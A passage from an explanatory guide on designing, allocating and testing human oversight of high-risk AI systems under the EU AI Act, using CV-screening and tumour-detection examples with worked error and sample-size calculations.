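| Override | (d) | The recruiter moves an applicant to the shortlist before the rejection goes out | Overriding may take more clicks than agreeing |
| Reverse | (d) | The recruiter withdraws a rejection and reopens the application | The employer may already have filled the job |
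| Stop in a safe state | (e) | The system stops screening, keeps held rejections unsent and passes new applications to recruiters | A restart may send the held emails |

An oversight function helps only if the overseer can use it. Gaube and colleagues break this down into conditions that a provider can check one at a time. For monitoring, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the circumstances. A recruiter who can see a misread date but needs a manager's permission to change the result lacks the authority to intervene, and if the permission takes six days, the override comes too late.

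The interface also has to help the overseer decide whether to act. Recital 73 of the Act calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that people should be able to see the likely effects of an intervention, end it quickly and undo it. In the CV system, a recruiter about to stop screening for a whole job should see how many applications will move to the manual queue. If they picked the wrong job, they should be able to restart the screening without losing anything.

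The safe state depends on how the system is used. For the CV system it is fairly simple, since delaying a rejection for a few days harms nobody. An insulin pump that switches off could leave a patient without the insulin they need. AESIA expects every system to have a way to deactivate it immediately, and refers to a business continuity plan for restoring the process that depends on it. The provider therefore has to design what happens after the system stops as carefully as the stop button.

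In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that Recital 73 also calls, where appropriate, for constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that responds to its human operator. In the CV system, the email software could be set not to send any rejection that a recruiter has blocked, whatever the model later recommends.

Records make these functions easier to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 14 into items an assessor can confirm, such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions and decisions. AESIA recommends that the system log both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. A reviewer can then compare the two and see whether the person accepted or overrode the proposal.

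### The two-person check for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14(5) generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, in addition to the other oversight measures.

The hard part of the design is making sure the two reviewers judge "separately". Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always goes along with it, the figure stays at 10%.

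Clause 5.8 of the draft standard has headings for technical measures that prevent unreviewed identifications and for mechanisms that keep reviewers independent. A provider could lock each match until two different accounts have confirmed it. It could also hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and send disagreements to a third person. The two reviewers may still make the same mistake, because both are looking at the same blurred image.

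### Is the measure enough?

The provider now has to estimate how much risk the measure removes. One simple formula for the CV system is:

errors left = errors made × (1 − share seen × share noticed × share corrected in time)

The Act does not prescribe the following calculation, which is only an illustration. Suppose recruiters see a random half of all applications, notice 60% of the wrongful rejections they see, and correct 95% of those in time. Of 300 people wrongly rejected each month, about 215 would still be rejected (300 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.95)). At three minutes each, checking 5,000 applications takes 250 hours a month, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. If the provider's limit is 100 wrongful rejections a month, oversight alone is far from enough.

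| Arrangement | Errors made | Seen | Noticed | Corrected in time | Errors left | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters check a random half | 300 | 50% | 60% | 95% | 215 | 250 |
| Recruiters check a random half and never miss an error | 300 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 150 | 250 |
| Recruiters check every application | 300 | 100% | 60% | 95% | 129 | 500 |
| Alerts flag a fifth of applications, containing 80% of the errors | 300 | 80% | 60% | 95% | 163 | 100 |
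| The provider cuts the error rate to 1%, and recruiters check a random half | 100 | 50% | 60% | 95% | 72 | 250 |

Better training cannot bring the half sample within the limit, since even recruiters who caught every error in it would leave 150 errors. Doubling the hours meets the limit only if recruiters also notice just over 70% of the errors. Good alerts save a lot of time, but they still leave more errors than a full check. Only the last arrangement meets the limit. An error rate slightly below 1.4% would also meet it with the same review, but under Article 9(5) a provider cannot settle for that rate if reaching 1% is technically feasible.

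The formula also gives some support to AESIA's preference for checking every case. If recruiters spread the same 250 hours over all 10,000 applications, they would have 90 seconds for each. They would leave fewer errors than with the half sample as long as they noticed more than 30% of them, which is half the share they notice with twice the time. A provider would have to test whether they do.

All these results assume independence, meaning that every error is equally likely to be seen, noticed and corrected. Real errors rarely fit this assumption. An improved model may remove the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, which recruiters will find harder to spot. If they notice only 30% of the remaining 100 errors, about 86 will be left instead of 72.

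Like the simpler calculation for the hiring tool, the formula ignores the errors that overseers add. If recruiters wrongly reject 3% of 1,000 suitable applicants whom the system shortlisted, they add 30 errors to the 72, which puts the total back above the limit. A provider should therefore treat such a formula as a quick way to rule out measures that cannot work, not as proof that a measure works.

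### Recording why the measure fits

The provider should explain how its choice fits the risk, autonomy and context of use, the three factors in Article 14(3), because the same model can need different oversight in different settings. The CV system affects thousands of people and rejects them by default, and its users have little time for each case. That justifies the five-day hold, the alerts and a regular review of outcomes. If a small firm uses the same model only to sort twelve applications, and the owner reads them all anyway, a clear explanation of the scores and an easy way to ignore them may be enough.

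Article 14(3) also refers to measures built into the system "when technically feasible". If software could hold rejections automatically, a provider should therefore expect to explain why it relies on the employer to delay them by hand.

A useful record for the CV system would link the wrong rejections to the five-day hold and the recruiters' review. It would name the person responsible and state the calculation's assumptions that recruiters see half the applications, notice 60% of errors, correct 95% of those in time and spend three minutes on each case. It would also list the alternatives the provider rejected, such as approval of every decision, and give the reasons. Gaube and colleagues' template covers much of this, with fields for the signals an overseer receives, how often they check, how they decide and what they can do.

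Clause 5.2 of the draft ends with a heading on reviewing oversight assignments. Written assumptions make such a review possible. If the employer later cuts its reviewers from two to one, a reader of the file can see that half the applications will no longer get three minutes each and that the provider's estimate of the remaining risk no longer holds.

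## What may the provider leave to the deployer?

Some assumptions in such a record, such as three minutes for each application, depend on the employer rather than the provider. The Act allows a provider to leave an oversight measure for the deployer to carry out, but the provider must still choose the measure, explain it, and have good grounds for expecting that deployers can carry it out.

### Built-in measures and deployer measures

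Article 14(3) lets a provider use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. Under point (a), the provider identifies a measure and, when technically feasible, builds it into the system. Under point (b), the provider identifies measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer" (European Commission consolidated text). For the software that flags suspected tumours on scans, the provider could build in a screen that hides the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. It could also specify that a second radiologist rereads a sample of unmarked scans every week, which only the hospital can arrange.

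Under both points, the provider must identify the measure before it sells the system or puts it into service. If a hospital later adds its own check, patients may be safer, but the provider can't use that check to show that the system complied when it was sold.

The word "appropriate" limits what a provider can pass on. Punzi and colleagues' compliance checklist for recruitment systems covers whether a deployer's measures are also feasible and whether the provider has supplied instructions for them. Article 9(5) keeps the provider from assuming an ideal overseer and also requires it to consider the likely context of use. A monthly statistical comparison of missed tumours may suit a university hospital with its own data team. A clinic with two radiologists probably couldn't manage it, so a provider that sells to both would have to build the comparison into the software or find a simpler check.

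Article 14(4) applies to both kinds of measure, so the provider must always supply the functions that overseers need. A hospital can decide which radiologists may overrule the software, but it can't add an override function that the software lacks. The deployer is left mostly to decide who oversees the system, for how long and with what authority.

The draft oversight standard may be stricter. DIN lists the heading "Limitations on residual risk" under clause 5.4, and the heading suggests a limit on how much risk a provider may leave to deployers. The limit could be a maximum level of risk, or a rule that the system must still meet the provider's criteria if the deployer's measures partly fail.

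### What the instructions for use must say

A deployer can only carry out a measure it knows about. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, including several items that relate to oversight. The information must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers.

| Article 13(3) | Required information | Example for the tumour software |
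|---|---|---|
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy and what may affect it | The share of tumours it misses, and how much that share rises with older scanners |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, including misuse | Radiologists who look only at marked areas will miss what the software missed |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific groups | The software misses more tumours in younger patients |
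| (b)(iv) and (vii) | Where applicable, help with explaining and interpreting the output | What a score of 0.7 means |
| (d) | The oversight measures, including technical measures that help with interpretation | The order of reading, the weekly second reading, and who does each |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | How to find scans on which a radiologist overruled the software |

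Help with interpretation has to be specific enough to change what the overseer does. A score of 0.7 might mean that 70% of scans with that score contain a tumour, or only that the scan looks more suspicious than 70% of the others. A radiologist who confuses the two could badly misjudge the risk. The draft standard covers interpretation support and training material under separate headings.

Article 13(3) doesn't mention staffing, time, competence or authority, but there is a good argument that the instructions must cover them when a measure depends on them. "A radiologist reviews each scan" is an incomplete description if the provider estimated the risk on the assumption that a specialist has four minutes per scan. A rushed reading is also a foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks, so it falls under point (b)(iii). VDE expects the standard to include competency requirements for the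 deployer's overseers among the information in the instructions. Clause 6.1 of the current draft deals with instructions for use.

The right level of detail for the instructions is harder to determine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives maximum durations for oversight tasks as an example of a possible requirement, and warns that such requirements could multiply endlessly. A provider could sensibly include every assumption that, if false, would change its risk estimate. For the tumour software, these might be the radiologist's qualification, four minutes per scan, a limit on hours without a break, and authority to overrule the software without asking a manager.

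### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The word "support" is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to give overseers enough time. The deployer must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

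The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A deployer that creates the risk by ignoring the instructions has already breached its duty to follow them.

Sources disagree on how far these duties oblige a deployer to set up the provider's measures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the obligations minimal, because a general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspension. VDE lists implementing the oversight measures among the deployer's tasks and cites Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources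 "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The wording supports VDE, since it lets the deployer choose how to implement the measures but assumes that it will implement them. If a measure is vague, however, the deployer's duty is also vague and hard to enforce. An authority could not easily show that a hospital had failed to "ensure adequate staffing", whereas a hospital that schedules 90 scans an hour has plainly departed from an instruction to schedule no more than 15.

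Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* text requires this of public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III systems, and of any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council would need an assessment for the hiring tool, but a private employer generally would not. The assessment must identify specific risks of harm, taking into account the information the provider supplied under Article 13, and describe how the deployer implements the oversight measures according to the instructions. If the instructions omit how long a review takes, the deployer has no figure for judging whether it has enough reviewers.

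The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI department. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft of that template (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

### When the deployer allows only seconds per case

The provider and the deployer can each easily assume that the other has taken care of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's account of helping deployers prepare, lists the belief "That is the vendor's job" first among common gaps. The provider may assume that deployers will supply a careful reviewer, even though no customer has agreed to pay for one.

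Suppose, with invented figures, that the tumour software misses 50 of every 1,000 tumours, and the provider's limit is 15 undetected tumours after a radiologist's review. The provider assumes that a radiologist with four minutes per scan catches 80% of the tumours the software misses, which leaves 10. A busy hospital then allows its radiologists 40 seconds per scan, and they catch 20%. This leaves 40 tumours undetected, although the software works as the provider described.

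If the provider had improved the software until it missed only 18, the same rushed radiologists would fail to catch about 14 of those, just within the limit. A provider can run this calculation before sale, using a pessimistic estimate of the share of misses the overseer will catch. If the result exceeds the limit, the system is safe only in hospitals that follow the instructions closely, and the provider needs some reason to believe that they will.

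### Who is answerable?

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the provider as responsible for design and development, and the deployer as responsible for organisational implementation. Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 the deployer, and one party's breach does not excuse the other's.

If the instructions don't mention the four minutes, the provider has left out information the hospital needed and has probably breached Article 13. The hospital may still have failed to give its radiologists the necessary support. If the instructions state four minutes and the hospital allows 40 seconds, the hospital is in breach of Article 26. The provider may also be in breach, because Article 14(2) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and a provider that sells to hospitals can foresee staff shortages. If the instructions require ten minutes and hardly any hospital can spare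 them, the measure was never appropriate for deployers, and the provider can't rely on it to reduce the risk.

The radiologist has no separate duties under either article, but may still get the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approves 300 of an AI system's proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours without a break. It borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a failure they lacked the authority or information to prevent. It argues that under data protection law the organisation remains accountable, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's similar warning that overseers may become a "liability sponge".

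Compensation for victims is less settled. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025. Data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions, so *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* goes a little too far in concluding that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will settle whether the human fallback is real. Andrews reports that once the high-risk rules apply, how closely people followed the instructions will matter when a system causes harm.

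### Contracts, training and technical limits

A contract can commit the hospital to a maximum number of scans per hour, give the provider access to the logs it needs to check compliance, and make the hospital pay if it breaks the agreement. The contract can't release the provider from Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* adds that such commitments bind only as far as a court will enforce them, so a clause with a very large penalty may deter less than it seems to. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers, but not for those between providers and deployers.

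Training helps when overseers lack knowledge. The provider can teach radiologists which tumours the software tends to miss, and can require them to complete a course before the software lets them sign off scans. But training does not give radiologists more time if they have only 40 seconds to review each scan.

Technical limits can deal with time more directly, because they build into the product what the provider would otherwise assume about the deployer. The software could let each radiologist sign off at most 15 scans an hour, hold the rest in a queue and alert a manager when the queue grows. Under Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider can't guarantee that for another organisation's staff, but restricting sign-off to qualified users comes close.

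These limits have drawbacks. A strict cap could delay an urgent scan, so the radiologist needs a way to override it that leaves a record. A minimum reading time keeps the scan open on the screen, but the provider can't make the radiologist look at it. The provider should therefore be cautious about claiming that a timer alone greatly reduces risk.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a deployer can become a provider and take on the duty to design oversight. This happens when the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service, substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on names and trademarks is "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the obligations differently.

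Understaffing alone does not turn a deployer into a provider. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an earlier draft of the quality management standard, closely follows the Act's definition of a substantial modification. Such a modification is a change to the system after sale or first use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A hospital that gives radiologists 40 seconds has changed its rota but not the system, so it remains a deployer, though one in breach of the provider's instructions.

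If the hospital's IT department disables the screen that hides the software's marks until the first reading, it changes the system in a way that could affect compliance with Article 14, so the hospital may have become the provider. If the manufacturer offered the setting and assessed the software with and without the screen, the hospital is only using an option. A manufacturer that lets customers switch off an oversight function should therefore include the switched-off version in its risk assessment. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

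When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider ceases to be one for that specific system but must help the new provider. Since the amendment of July 2026, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The new provider needs all of these to work out what its overseers should look for.

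The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have to design and justify the oversight itself, with little information about how the chatbot fails. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model it uses to agree in writing on information and technical access. The article does not specify whether the employer can insist on such an agreement when the chatbot's supplier has excluded high-risk use.

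## How can a provider show that oversight works?

The calculations so far all rely on guesses about how often people catch errors: that recruiters notice 60% of the wrongful rejections they see, or that a radiologist with four minutes per scan catches 80% of the tumours the software misses. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, and a provider that relies on guesses like these must test them too.

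### What Article 9 requires

Under Article 9(6), the provider must test a high-risk system to find the most appropriate risk management measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so the provider of the CV-screening system must test oversight as well as the model's accuracy. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions, under the rules of Article 60. Under Article 9(8), the provider can test at any suitable point in development but must test before sale or first use. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose (European Commission consolidated text).

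An oversight metric could be the share of wrongful rejections that recruiters catch, and a probabilistic threshold could be "more than 60%, at the 5% significance level". The provider has to set both in advance, as with its risk acceptability criteria, so that the test can fail. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that, in hindsight, a company can justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one.

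The draft risk management standard, in the sample from iTeh Standards, defines a test plan as a written document in the risk management file that sets out the objectives of the tests and the means and schedule for achieving them. A plan dated before the test is the easiest way to prove that the threshold came first. Under the draft, real-world testing can include a usability study. The draft oversight standard has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", but it takes up less than a page according to DIN's contents list, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed protocol. EN 18286 covers the company's general verification procedures.

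A provider that subtracts caught errors from its residual risk is relying on a catch rate, which it can't measure by inspecting software. Article 9 can be read as covering tests of systems, not people, and Article 14 as requiring the provider only to "enable" overseers. That reading may be enough for a provider whose system meets its risk criteria without an overseer.

### Does the stop function exist, and do people use it?

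The provider does not need recruiters to show that a stop function exists. In the CV system, an engineer triggers the stop under normal load, under heavy load and halfway through a batch, and checks each time that the system halts in its safe state. These tests take little effort, and the provider can repeat them automatically after every update.

To show that people use the stop function correctly, the provider has to test it with people. It could ask recruiters to work with the system while a fault develops, such as an update that makes the model reject everyone with a two-column CV. The tester records whether the recruiters notice, how long they take, and whether they stop the screening or just keep correcting single cases. Even if the button works, recruiters might not press it because they attribute the extra rejections to a weak group of applicants or worry about being blamed for delaying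 recruitment.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. The first three are also the conditions for holding a person morally responsible for the outcome. The tests in the table are examples for the CV system.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | Recruiters block a rejection, and the tester checks that no email goes out |
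| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the available actions | Recruiters say what went wrong in a case and what blocking the rejection would do |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, decide and follow through | The tester compares catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | The tester checks whether recruiters' overrides favour one group of applicants |

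Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so the conditions don't give the provider a pass mark. The conditions are more useful for working out why a test went badly. If recruiters understand the faults but still let them through, more explanation on the screen probably won't help. The recruiters may have conflicting roles, like the HR manager in one of the paper's examples, who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview.

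Providers have the least influence over the overseer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that good intentions are more likely when the work is motivating and satisfying.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, with checklists at one end. An assessor using a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has received training and a warning about the tendency to trust AI too much. Checklists are quick, and auditors already use them for other requirements. But a tick beside "training" shows only that a course took place, and the list of possible items is open-ended.

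A provider can also test oversight empirically. Overseers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. A provider can also run a controlled experiment, for example by giving two groups of overseers different kinds of explanation and comparing how many errors each group catches. These tests measure whether oversight works, but they are expensive and require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and a single study may be inconclusive. It is also unclear when an update or a change of staff requires a new test.

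Both kinds of test are difficult when nobody can be sure which outputs are wrong. A misread date is clearly an error, but people may disagree about whether an applicant with a career gap deserved an interview. The provider could avoid this problem by creating pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap. If the model shortlists one and rejects the other, the gap made the difference, and the tester can count how often recruiters notice.

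The paper suggests combining the two approaches, with an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. It also makes sense to require stronger evidence when more of the risk reduction depends on the overseer. A checklist and a short trial may be enough for the firm whose owner reads all twelve applications anyway, but the employer that rejects thousands of people by default needs measured catch rates.

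### A test with deliberate errors

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, suggests measuring them directly with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that a tester can see how people respond. In AESIA's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In a second example, a system for granting public aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs.

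AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. The test environment should have the same kind of data and cases as live use. The provider builds the mode and describes it in the manuals, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and for training.

A test by the deployer usually comes too late for Article 9(8), which requires testing before sale. The provider therefore needs to run its own test first, with people who resemble its customers' overseers. For the CV system, it could proceed as follows:

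1. Take the error types from the risk management file, such as misread dates and penalties for career gaps, and include subtle cases as well as obvious ones.
2. Recruit working recruiters from several companies, not the developers' colleagues.
3. Mix the errors into correct outputs and allow three minutes per application, as the instructions for use assume.
4. Record every decision and how long it took.
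5. Compare the results with the thresholds in the test plan.

The first result is the share of the tester's planted errors that recruiters corrected. This figure is not enough on its own, since a recruiter who overrides every output corrects every error. The provider therefore also needs the share of correct outputs that recruiters overrode.

Wrongful overrides can easily cancel out the benefit of oversight, because most outputs are correct. Suppose a system is wrong in 3% of cases, and overseers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is then 0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 3.1%, slightly higher than the 3% without an overseer. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they may not be. Inviting an unsuitable applicant to an interview wastes an hour or so, whereas a wrongful rejection can deprive somebody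 of a job.

The third measure is the time to act, from when an error becomes visible until its correction takes effect. The provider should report the share of errors corrected in time, because an average can hide late corrections. If recruiters correct most errors within a day but take eight days to correct a tenth of them, the five-day hold is too short for that tenth.

A low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias, because a recruiter might have misjudged the same CV without any AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a way to separate automation bias from ordinary error. The tester records each person's own judgement, shows them a wrong output, and counts how often they abandon a correct judgement. But asking for a judgement first can itself make people more independent, so the provider should measure the catch rate in a separate test without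 that step, unless users of the real product also give their own judgement first.

### How many errors does the test need?

Suppose the provider wants to show that overseers catch more than 90% of errors. It plants 29 independent errors, and the overseers catch all of them. If the true catch rate were 90%, the chance of this result would be 0.9 to the power 29, or about 0.047, and it would be smaller for any lower rate. The provider can therefore reject a true catch rate of 90% or less at the 5% significance level. Planting 28 errors would not be enough, because the chance of catching them all at a 90% rate would be about 0.052.

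The same calculation gives the number of errors for other thresholds.

| Catch rate the test must show overseers exceed | Errors needed if they catch all | Errors needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 75% | 11 | 18 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The provider has to choose its column before the test. If it plants 29 errors, sees one miss and then adds 17 more errors to reach 46, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 5% figure no longer holds.

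Small tests are also hard to pass. Overseers who catch 95% of errors on average would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time, so a good design would usually fail. A test with 100 errors makes more sense for the 60% catch rate assumed for the CV system. The recruiters would have to catch at least 69, and recruiters with a true rate of 70% would do so about 63% of the time. To pass more reliably, the provider needs a larger test or better oversight.

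It is important that the errors are independent. A test with 29 copies of the same misread date mostly shows whether people can spot that one mistake. Results from the same person also tend to resemble each other, because some recruiters are more careful than others. A standard correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If five recruiters each see 20 errors and *ρ* is 0.1, the 100 errors are equivalent to about 34 independent ones. With 20 recruiters seeing five errors each, the equivalent is about 71.

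The test must also include enough correct outputs. To show that recruiters wrongly override fewer than 2% of them, the provider needs at least 149 correct outputs with no wrongful overrides.

### Why the results may look too good

The better a system performs, the less a short test with planted errors may reveal about how vigilant overseers will be six months later. People usually know when they are being tested, and they expect to find mistakes. In daily work with a reliable system, they have little reason to look for them. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, overseers may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

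The time needed for testing makes the problem worse. If 3% of the outputs in the test are wrong, as in real use, recruiters have to review about 970 applications to encounter 29 errors, which takes roughly 48 hours at three minutes each. If the tester makes 30% of the outputs wrong, recruiters encounter 29 errors in less than five hours, but they soon learn to be suspicious.

A provider can reduce this effect by planting fewer errors, running the test over several normal working days and not telling participants which days contain errors. It should also check whether its safety case still holds if people catch fewer errors. Suppose the original CV system wrongly rejects 300 people a month, and recruiters check every application and correct 95% of the errors they notice in time. If they notice 80%, as in an imagined test, 72 wrongful rejections remain, within the limit of 100. If they notice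 only 50% in daily work, about 158 remain. After the sale, the provider can use override rates from live use to judge which figure is closer.

### Can published experiments replace a provider's own test?

Providers can use published research to decide which designs to try first, but the results depend heavily on the task. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest experiment on hiring and lending. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

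The researchers gave 474 professionals advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Another 460 had no AI. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Those without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as strongly with AI as without it.

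The researchers had told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not prevent the harm. These professionals also often rejected the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only the danger of relying on AI too much, but people can also reject good advice, so a high override rate in a test does not prove that oversight is careful.

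The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. It shows that a discriminatory tool can make people's decisions worse, but a provider needs to know whether human oversight improves the tool's outputs. Because the professionals often ignored the generic AI, their choices were probably less biased than if they had followed its recommendations. A provider can test for such an improvement with little effort by scoring the system's outputs before and after overseers correct them.

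*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared human recruiters, AI and a combination of the two. Recruiters' candidate lists were fairer on gender than those the AI produced alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results, which supports giving reviewers enough time. Human review also reduced bias in child welfare, where staff who reviewed an algorithm's outputs and used them selectively reduced the racial bias that the algorithm produced alone, according to *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024).

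The size of automation bias varies too. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias as how often people dropped their own identification of an object to follow contrary advice. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets were about as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. Their training may explain the lower rate, but the academy also selects its students, so the comparison can't show that training would reduce automation bias among recruiters.

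#### Effort, explanations and training

Small differences in effort can change what overseers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If recruiters can accept the CV system's rejection with one click but must write a justification to block it, the provider should expect them to correct fewer errors.

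Explanations help less reliably than the Act's emphasis on interpretation might suggest. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours showing the extracted dates beside the original CV, so that a recruiter can compare them at a glance. A list of numerical weights for each characteristic is much harder to check. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw explanations of this kind, and the discriminatory tool still influenced them.

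Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not force them to decide first. A provider that chooses between two designs by asking users which they prefer could therefore pick the one that protects applicants less.

Training has some effect. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors in training can get better at spotting them later, which supports AESIA's idea of using forced errors for training too. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias, but most of it remained (HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*).

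### Green's critique, and the replies to it

The best-known case against relying on oversight, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), predates most of these experiments. Green examined 41 policy documents and found two flaws. First, most research suggested that people could not do what the policies expected of them. Police in London, for instance, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were, while judges in the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. The second flaw follows from the first, since requiring oversight makes a faulty system seem safe and shifts the blame for its errors to its operator.

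Green doubts that better training and design can fully solve this. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Researchers have since replied in several ways. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed and point to operators who did catch automated errors. They also describe a design in which a person picks from a short list of answers, which the system builds to contain the right one with a chosen probability. This produced more accurate decisions on some tasks. Green's definition of oversight is also narrower than the Act's, because it covers only human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific decision. It leaves out, for example, a monthly comparison of rejection rates across groups of applicants, which an overseer can make without having to outperform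 the model on any single CV.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the occurrence and severity of harms, including harms that human intervention introduces. On its own, this settles the dispute by definition, since oversight that fails doesn't count as effective. But the provider can use the definition to decide what to measure, and it rules out reporting catch rates without also reporting wrongful overrides.

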